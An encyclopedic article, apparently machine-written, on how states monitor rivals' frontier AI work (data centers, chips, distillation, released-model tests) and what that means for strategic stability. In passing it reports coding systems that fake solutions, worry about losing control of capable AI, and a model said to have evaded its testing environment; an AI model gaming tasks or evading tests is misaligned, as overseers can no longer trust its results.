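# AI-enabled monitoring of rivals' frontier AI development and strategic stability

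## Why states watch each other's AI development, and what stability means

AI-enabled monitoring of frontier AI is the use of AI to collect, sift and interpret evidence about a rival's most advanced AI work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Governments, companies and private research groups all do this monitoring. They study a rival's power use, chip purchases and released models, as well as satellite images of its data centers. Governments also use spies. Most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China.

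Monitoring rivals' AI development matters for war and peace because a government acts on what it believes about a rival's progress. If it expects the rival to gain a decisive advantage, it may speed up its own program or attack while it still can. Better monitoring could correct that expectation if it is wrong, but it could also confirm it if it is right and help locate targets for an attack.

### How a frontier model comes about

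A frontier AI project needs many thousands of specialised chips, in a data center with enough electricity, cooling and fast internal wiring for them to work together on one problem. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) calls such a cluster a physical industrial installation and stresses how concentrated its supply chain is.

The next step is the training run, the long computation that produces the model. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Software feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. Engineers measure the run's total computation, or compute, in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. More compute tends to produce a better model, and the improvement follows regular curves called scaling laws.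 *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, puts the compute behind the largest current models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010.

After a model has learned language and general knowledge from much of the internet, it practises on harder and harder problems by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Miles Brundage describes this stage in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He expects reinforcement learning to carry models past human skill wherever a reliable signal of success exists, just as Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. Since late 2024, developers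 have also let models reason for longer before answering. This can add new capabilities without a new training run, as Daley points out, so a watcher who counts only training runs will miss some of the progress.

Deployment, putting the model to use, usually begins inside the developer or a government, where staff work with a model that outsiders may not know exists. Release to customers or the public comes later, either as a service or as files that anyone can download and run. The time between internal use and release varies. Brundage wrote in 2025 that companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks before release, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months.

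### What a rival might fear at each stage

States have reason to watch rivals' chips and data centers even when they are idle. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI systems that can do skilled work turn capital into labor, so a nation's power will depend on how good its systems are and how many chips it has to run them. On that view, a large new data center is an early sign of economic and military strength, whatever its owner trains there.

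A rival's training run raises fears of military advantage because it might produce a better weapon designer, hacker or planner than anyone else has. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that would let a state subdue rivals while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for example by wrecking their infrastructure through cyberattack, from a greater one that would let it cancel those deterrents too. Cancelling them would be very hard. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists three things a disarming strike must do at once: prevent the victim from launching on the first sensor warning, destroy every missile submarine within minutes, and find and destroy the mobile launchers on land. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will make such a strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power,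 because an attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions and a defender could respond with decoys, random movement and other means of delivery.

Fearon's argument about arsenals is persuasive, but it is not enough to predict how governments will behave. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, observes that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A government that mistakenly believes its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

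Further training and internal use also raise the worry that developers will lose control of a system. Brundage notes that reinforcement learning can give systems incentives that differ from what people want, as when some coding systems produce what looks like a solution instead of solving the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that lost control of a much more capable AI while rushing for superiority would endanger every other state as well. A rival therefore has a reason to watch a careless competitor even if it is sure the competitor means no harm.

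A developer's lead might also grow through internal use of its models. If the models help design their successors, each advance speeds up the next, so even a small lead could widen. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that laggards might be practically unable to catch up for as long as this growth continued. The extreme case is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

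Whether a state that is behind in AI has reason to attack depends largely on how quickly its rival's lead turns into power. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting, but that if crossing a threshold brings a sudden, decisive advantage, it may prefer attacking now to being in a worse position later. Such an attack would be preventive, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, rather than pre-emptive, meant to strike before an attack believed to be imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They propose a deterrence regime for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage.

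Releasing an AI system removes some of the secrecy around it and spreads its capabilities. The Associated Press reports in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. Private companies had built both, but that made little difference to his warning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently treated AlphaGo, a private firm's achievement, as an extension of American state power.

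### Where the competition stands in late 2026

American developers lead Chinese ones, but estimates of the margin depend on the measure. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March. The state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at about 3 percent in October. But by late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast that China could lag by up to nine months, citing American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

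These figures can all be right. A test score measures how well two models do on the same questions, while a lag in months measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. When progress is fast, a gap of a few points can correspond to a lag of many months. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July on the list of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but by mid-September it was ninth, the Associated Press reported. Such lists also omit models that developers use only in-house, because testers can't access them.

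### AI as the thing watched and as the watcher

AI plays two roles in this subject, and arguments go wrong when they confuse them. In the first, AI is what states monitor. A training run is the clearest example. It needs chips, power and coordination on a scale that is hard to hide, and, as Daley says, it can leave evidence before the model is complete.

In the second role, AI does the monitoring. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that AI could detect, classify and count nuclear bombers in optical and radar satellite images. People first label the aircraft in a large set of images, and a neural network is trained on these until it can identify aircraft in images outside that set. It can then scan every new image of an air base. This would be useful because satellites produce more images than any staff of human analysts could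 look at. According to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, one company, Planet, has more than 150 small satellites that photograph the entire Earth every day at a resolution of four meters, and 21 sharper ones that can return to a chosen spot about six times a day. But the bomber example is military, and success in counting aircraft would not prove that the same method can determine what the chips inside a windowless building are doing.

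As AI improves, a rival's next training run becomes more alarming, and the watcher's analysis may become quicker. Daley adds that AI can also improve evasion. "AI leaves less time to react" could therefore mean that the rival's project moves faster, or that the watcher's alarms come faster and put leaders under pressure to act. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

### Strategic stability

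Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up against each other. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where people have used it loosely. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three common meanings, from narrow to broad: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to enlarge a nuclear force, the absence of war between nuclear states, and peaceful relations in general. Acton argues for a narrow meaning because people who use the term differently misunderstand each other's arguments.

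Crisis stability is the absence of an incentive to strike first. Thomas Schelling, the economist who worked out the theory in 1960, saw that fear of a surprise attack could itself push a government to attack. American bombers of the early 1950s are an example. Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) recounts a calculation by Albert Wohlstetter of RAND that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers that the United States would move overseas to prepare for war. This vulnerability gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike before the bombers took off, and it gave Washington a reason to launch them at the first alarm. The same reasoning lay behind the later American policy of putting a single warhead on each land-based missile. A missile with several warheads is a more attractive target because an attacker can destroy them all with one or two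 warheads.

Arms-race stability is the absence of an incentive to build up arms. Acton gives the example of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who was content with a limited long-range nuclear force until early 1962. He then learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Fear for the survival of Soviet forces appears to have contributed to both the decision to send missiles to Cuba and a major build-up of long-range weapons. Acton regards the two kinds of instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, because a state that fears a first strike can respond by launching within minutes or by building up its forces over years.

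For AI, a first strike might be a cyberattack on a training run or a missile aimed at a data center, and a build-up would mean more chips and larger training runs. The borrowed concept fits AI imperfectly because governments mostly fear that a rival is about to become too strong, rather than that it is about to attack, as in the classic nuclear case. Either fear can lead to a first strike. The standard remedy for the nuclear fear is a retaliatory force that can survive an attack, but this does less for a government that expects to lose its position without being attacked.

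### The same sensor can help and hurt

Satellites that count bombers and missile silos support arms-race stability. If each side can see that the other has not expanded its arsenal, neither has to plan for the worst. FAS makes this case for replacing inspectors with remote sensing. But the same kind of satellite can damage crisis stability by locating mobile missile launchers, which survive because the enemy does not know where they are. Fetter and Sankaran warn that small satellites, combined with machine learning and other new technologies, could allow persistent tracking of these launchers, exposing them to a first strike. They add that new technology may also help forces hide and keep communicating. The effect on stability depends largely on how often the sensor returns, because occasional counts are enough to verify a limit, but an attacker needs to know where a launcher is now.

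Better tracking can intensify the arms race. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) notes that building more missiles is one way to offset an enemy's improved reconnaissance.

Moscow made a similar complaint in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's reconnaissance aircraft. Eisenhower offered the photographs as reassurance against surprise attack, but the Soviet government replied, as Gerson recounts, that a party holding such information might use it to carry one out. The objection served Soviet secrecy, but it had some merit. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls the problem a trade-off between transparency and security. To let a rival verify that certain bases don't hold a weapon, a state must reveal where the bases are, which gives the rival a list of targets. Data centers raise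 the same problem. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats those that train and run military AI as plausible targets and compares them with the airfields and silos on Cold War target lists.

### Two claims and an opposing view

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025, and most other work directly about monitoring frontier AI followed in 2025 and 2026. Because this literature is new, the debate relies on nuclear history and scenarios.

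One concern is that AI-enabled monitoring shortens warning time, the interval between when a watcher concludes that a dangerous development is under way and when it is too late to respond. Decision time, the part of that interval leaders have for deliberation, would shrink too. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, write that for most of the nuclear age, better awareness was considered a way to extend decision time and reduce miscalculation. They now doubt that the benefit is automatic, because new systems produce more information than analysts can easily digest, some of that information can be deliberately falsified, and an adversary may interpret intrusive surveillance as preparation for an attack.

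The other claim is that monitoring starts a race between detection and concealment, in which rivals respond to each improvement in detection by hiding better. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes such a "hider-finder competition" over nuclear forces and predicts that AI will help both sides. Researchers have begun to examine where AI projects themselves could be hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a data center on the seabed is feasible but makes sense only for an owner who values concealment above cost.

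Sarah Kreps takes the opposing view in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that the danger lies in ambiguity. From 1945 to 1962, Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If rivals could follow each other's AI progress through published test results, the scale of training and other visible signs, they would have less cause to assume the worst. She assumes moderate openness and concedes that a state may gain by staying secretive while its rival opens up.

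A harder problem is that there may be no clear sign when a rival builds the first superintelligent AI. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then, according to the Modern War Institute essay, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligent AI. Pruet and colleagues warn that a government may strike out of fear if it can't monitor its rivals well, but that good monitoring may make it confident enough to think it can win.

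## What can be observed, and how it differs from conventional warning data

A frontier AI project leaves evidence for years before outsiders can use the model it produces. The early evidence is physical, such as cleared land, cooling units and shipments of chips, and it shows how much computing power a rival will have. Evidence of what the rival has achieved comes mostly from papers and released models, after the work is done. AI is mainly the subject of this monitoring, but analysts also use it to search permit files, for instance, and some AI tools can interpret satellite images.

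### Land, cooling, power and chips

Land clearing is usually the first sign of a new data center that satellites can detect. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the research group Epoch AI's public database of large AI sites, puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power at one to 3.6 years. One gigawatt is about what a million American homes use. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, can show bare ground and new roofs. But a half-built data center looks much like a warehouse, so analysts generally need a news report or a permit to know where to look.

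Images can also be used to check builders' claims. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images showed land being cleared in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for an initial phase. A government that relied on the first opening date would have expected the computing power more than a year too early.

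Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a modern AI data center produces so much that its cooling equipment stands on the roof or around the building. This equipment distinguishes the site from a warehouse and gives a first measure of its size, but it appears towards the end of construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of a Chinese site, describes a building that was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers. The towers were in place by March 2026, and the building was running by May.

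Power equipment gives a second measure of size. Backup generators stand in rows beside the halls, substations have visible transformers (although in China a building often covers them), and gas turbines have exhaust stacks. According to FAS, an analyst could infer the capacity of a new substation at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis because it resembled a neighboring one with a known capacity of about 150 megawatts (MW). The local utility's announcement broadly confirmed the estimate. Aerial photographs of the same site in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where the company had permits for 15. American permit applications can reveal generators and building plans before anything is built, but plans change, and many countries do not put such files online. Ordinary satellite photographs do not show how much electricity a finished site is using.

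Chip purchases are a better guide to computing power than buildings, which may be empty. Customs records are the main public source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from them that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

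Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so a count of data centers in China misses them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented capacity made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, much of it in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk had put the share above a third in April but revised the figure when it built a new model. A revision that large is a reason to treat any single national total with caution.

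Evidence of a chip purchase may appear after the chips are already in use. Epoch assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale, or four for Huawei's chips. It published its estimate of chip smuggling through 2025 in April 2026, when most of the smuggled chips could already have been in use.

### People, traffic, papers and released models

Researchers' movements can show a change in priorities before any model exists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* includes the professional activities of developers' scientists among the things a state might watch. If several specialists in one technique join the same company, or well-known researchers stop appearing at conferences, a rival may reasonably suspect a new project. But people change jobs for many other reasons, and these signs don't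 show whether a project is succeeding. Cars outside a data center show even less, and FAS treats them only as a sign that staff are on site.

The companies that run AI models are best placed to see foreign developers' use of those models. To distill a stronger model, a developer must send it a great many questions and copy its answers. Three American security agencies described this pattern in a September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reported that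 a Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the accusations as an attack on the country's AI industry.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the signs the agencies want providers to look for. Accounts run around the clock without the pauses of human users, new subscriptions reach maximum use immediately, and groups of accounts act in coordination. The companies hide their origin behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and spread requests over many accounts.

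The questions can reveal which skills a rival is trying to improve, and can do so early, because the answers go into a model that is still in training. The skills listed in the advisory include legal work, software engineering and mathematics. But the public learned of this traffic late. Kimi K3, which the advisory says Moonshot trained using data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already available in July.

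The traffic does not show how much the rival depends on distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and cite its scale as evidence, but billions of tokens are a small fraction of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. The agencies may still be right, because answers from a stronger model can be worth far more per token than ordinary web pages.

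Published papers explain methods, and sometimes costs, that satellites cannot reveal, but they appear after the work is done and include only what their authors choose. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable indication of the chips used for more than 40 percent of the models it examined. A sudden lack of papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. That inference is harder in AI, where companies also withhold results for commercial reasons.

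A released model is the best evidence of capability, but it usually arrives last. If the developer publishes the model's files, a rival government can run the model on its own machines and test it as often as it likes. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart did so with Kimi K3, and NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23.

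The institutes first tried Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2 percent on average, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, which the American models did on 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average but completed all 32 in one of ten attempts, which an analyst who looked only at the averages would have missed.

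These tests show only a lower limit on what a model can do, because better software around the model or more computing time per task may bring out skills that the testers did not see. The British institute had earlier estimated that openly available models trailed the leaders by four to seven months. Like the public rankings, that estimate leaves out in-house models.

### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

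Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public method for estimating computing power from photographs. Analysts first locate a site using announcements, news reports, databases and images. They confirm that it is a data center by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Then they buy images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which are sharp enough to count the fans on each cooling unit.

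Analysts then estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its visible features (floor area, number of fans and fan diameter). At a Google building in Omaha, for example, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied.

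Some of the heat that the units remove comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides by an overhead to get IT power, the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying IT power by another factor gives the power of the whole facility, including cooling. By default, Epoch uses 1.2 for companies with efficient buildings, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

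To get from power to chips, analysts need to know what kind of chip is inside. Sometimes the owner has disclosed it. Otherwise Epoch infers the type from its records of which company owned which chips when the building opened, allowing for the delay between sale and use. The number of chips follows:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and networking that support the AI chips. Finally, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and divides by the peak speed of an H100 to get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents. An H100's peak speed is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch says most frontier training runs use.

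Epoch gives error margins for its estimates of both cooling capacity and IT power. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of the reference figure in cases where it had some other reference. A separate analysis suggests that four in five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

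The 77-to-118 range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model after comparing it with some of the same reference data. A harder test would use sites that played no part in the adjustment, preferably outside the United States. Misidentifying equipment can also cause errors larger than any of these margins. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model can't be used on them.

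### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch applied the method to a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably do not house powerful AI chips. Four buildings, two in the west zone and two in the south, have dense cooling and a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW. An analyst who only counted buildings would have overestimated the site's capacity.

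Three of the four seemed to be running by August. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts" because satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades move in between. These signs show that the cooling is on, but not what the chips are computing.

Epoch lists 170 MW of IT power in operation at Horinger, well below 286 MW. Part of the difference is the fourth building, which Epoch expected to open in December. The rest appears to come from an allowance for empty racks. Epoch multiplies capacity by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy rate for the area, which would reduce 286 MW to roughly the 216 MW it lists for all four buildings.

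Epoch estimates from its records of Huawei's chip sales that the three running buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center by that measure.

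The upper end of the interval is almost four times the lower, but this hardly affects the comparison, since even 141,000 would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. The power figure has some independent support. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch compared it with the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). But those checks can't confirm the type or number of chips, and the chip estimate depends on sales records and an assumed delay.

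Horinger is one site, so the 7 percent does not measure China's overall position. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts one of them at 123,000 H100-equivalents and says that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips.

The record also suggests how much notice such monitoring provides. Land clearing began in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running in June 2025. The latest images used in the November study were from August. A government with its own satellites could work faster, but a delay of a few months does little harm when monitoring construction.

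### From a power estimate to a training run

Suppose that an analyst has found a site with 130 MW of IT power and wants to know how large a training run it could support. If the chips are H100s, and each needs about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server and network, the site holds about 100,000 of them. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a training run might achieve 40 percent of that peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The run's total is therefore:

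100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Each input to this calculation is an assumption. If the chips are Huawei's, the same power supports less computing. Epoch's figures imply about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Horinger and about 1,200 for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists at about 946 MW. At those rates, 130 MW would support about 62,000 or 156,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The table varies the chip type first and then adds one further unknown in each row. The ranges for utilization and training share are illustrative.

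| Unknown added | Range assumed | Compute in 90 days (10^26 FLOP) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 H100s, 40% utilization, all for training | 3.1 | 1 |
| Chip type | 62,000 to 156,000 H100-equivalents | 1.9 to 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 1.4 to 6.0 | 4 |
| Share of chips used for training | 25% to 100% | 0.36 to 6.0 | 17 |
| IT power | 93 to 182 MW (a factor of 1.4 either way) | 0.26 to 8.4 | 33 |
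| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 0.26 to 17 | 65 |

The last row is there because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the chips stay equally busy, that doubles the total.

The extremes require every assumption to err in the same direction, so the true figure is probably much closer to the middle. Even so, an outside observer who knew only the site's power could not tell whether a 90-day training run there had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above that threshold.

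Better photographs would narrow some of these gaps, and sales records or a source at the supplier can identify the chip. But photographs would not narrow the largest gap, the share of chips in use for training, which alone widens the range in the table fourfold. That share depends on decisions inside the company that may change from week to week. The length of the run is also unknown, because an observer may see that a building is warm for a year without knowing whether it housed one long run, several short ones or none.

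### Why capacity does not reveal purpose or capability

Developers can use the same chips to train a model and to serve it to customers, so it is hard to tell from outside a data center which they are doing. Epoch AI describes the sites in its database as places where companies may experiment on, train and deploy models. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, in a project planned to reach gigawatt scale. The company reportedly plans to use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train on them. A satellite image of the finished site would be equally consistent with that use and with a large training run.

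Training and customer use are also becoming harder to tell apart inside the data center, because the trial and error of reinforcement learning uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does. Even an observer who could measure the activity of individual servers might have trouble distinguishing heavy use of a chatbot from the training of its successor.

AI Frontiers gives an example of how a government could misread such evidence. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was in fact preparing a national cloud-computing service.

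Capability is even harder to infer, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The standard example is DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Released in January 2025, it rivaled leading American systems, although DeepSeek had used far less infrastructure. The Cipher Brief, a security publication quoted in AI Frontiers, reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and suggested that American intelligence had not followed up its initial research. Counting China's chips would have given little warning, since R1's developers credited much of the result to algorithms.

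But officials missed R1 at least partly because they were not paying enough attention to public evidence. DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024 for anyone to test, and in December it published V3, the model on which R1 was built, with a technical report.

The September 2026 advisory explains DeepSeek's low costs differently. It calls the published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the value of data obtained through distillation. This is plausible, but the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It places the distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. Several others on the list came out after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Under either explanation of the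 low costs, the decisive input would not have been visible in photographs of a data center.

Kimi K3 was another surprise in July 2026, even though governments and investors had spent 18 months watching Chinese developers closely. Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* called its performance a surprising breakthrough for a company that had been overshadowed by DeepSeek.

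Internal deployment is the hardest stage to observe. On December 5, 2026, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. A foreign analyst could have known the size of both companies' data centers to within a factor of two and still had no reason to expect the announcement. A rival's intelligence service would want to know about the ability to find such weaknesses, and the public learned of it because the companies chose to disclose it.

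Spies or intercepted messages can sometimes fill this gap. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained an unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of them, but would not say how Washington knew. According to the report, the model was expected as soon as the following week. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If V4 was the model the official described, Washington had two months' notice of it but was wrong about the timing.

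Governments and commentators may fill the remaining gaps with whatever they can count. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that many American claims about China's AI advantage mistake resources for useful capabilities and ambitions for achievements. Qian thinks that fear of losing the race makes people overreact to evidence that confirms it. Tests of released models can only partly relieve that fear, because someone who suspects a secret advantage can always suppose that the best model hasn't been tested.

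### Missiles, nuclear tests and fissile material

Conventional warning systems usually detect something closely tied to the danger. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Seismometers record the waves that an underground nuclear explosion sends through the earth. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards use accounting and inspections to track the uranium and plutonium needed to build a nuclear bomb.

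| | Missile launch (infrared) | Underground nuclear test (seismic) | Diversion of fissile material (safeguards) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical signature | Hot rocket exhaust | Waves through the ground | Mass and radiation of the material | Cooling and power equipment; nothing specific to a dangerous capability |
| Ambiguity | Low, but space launches and reflected sunlight can mislead | Low for large explosions; small ones can resemble earthquakes or mine blasts | Moderate; measurement error in large plants can mask small losses | High; one building can train models, serve customers or do both |
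| Time scale | Detection within minutes; about 30 minutes' flight between continents | Minutes to hours after the explosion | A detection goal of one month to one year, depending on the material | Years for construction, months for training; capability may be visible only at release |
| Independent second sensor | Ground radar | Air sampling for radioactive gases and particles | Cameras, seals and swabs for traces of material | Substations, permits and chip sales for capacity; mainly espionage for unreleased models |
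| Known ground truth | Many observed test launches | More than 2,000 nuclear tests, many of them announced | Declared stocks that inspectors can measure | A few sites with known power or chips; no example of the system states fear most |

Radar is a valuable second sensor for missile warning because it fails for different reasons than infrared satellites do. Reflected sunlight can trigger a false alarm in an infrared satellite, as it did in a Soviet one in 1983, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. If each of two independent sensors raised a false alarm on one day in a thousand, both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days. Combining evidence about AI rarely helps this much. When cooling units, substations and generators all indicate 200 MW of power at a site, an analyst can be fairly sure of that figure. But their agreement adds no evidence that the site is training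 a dangerous model, because all three measure power.

Ground truth lets engineers learn how often a sensor is wrong. Operators of early-warning satellites have watched test launches for decades and know what a real launch looks like. Epoch can check its power estimates against a handful of sites. Leaders would care most about whether a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, but there is no ground truth for that judgment because no one has ever gained such an advantage.

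Safeguards on fissile material are the closest of the three parallels, since they also track an ingredient over months or years. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses fixed amounts, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, at which it can't exclude the possibility of a bomb. No fixed amount of computing yields a dangerous AI system. As algorithms improve, a given capability needs less computing, so a threshold that was well chosen one year may be too high the next. Nuclear inspectors also have the state's cooperation, which no rival now gives for frontier AI.

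In other respects, AI development is easier to observe than uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on well under a megawatt and fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The largest AI sites need close to a thousand megawatts, and their cooling equipment stands outdoors. Epoch, a private group, estimates that its database, built mostly from public sources, covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

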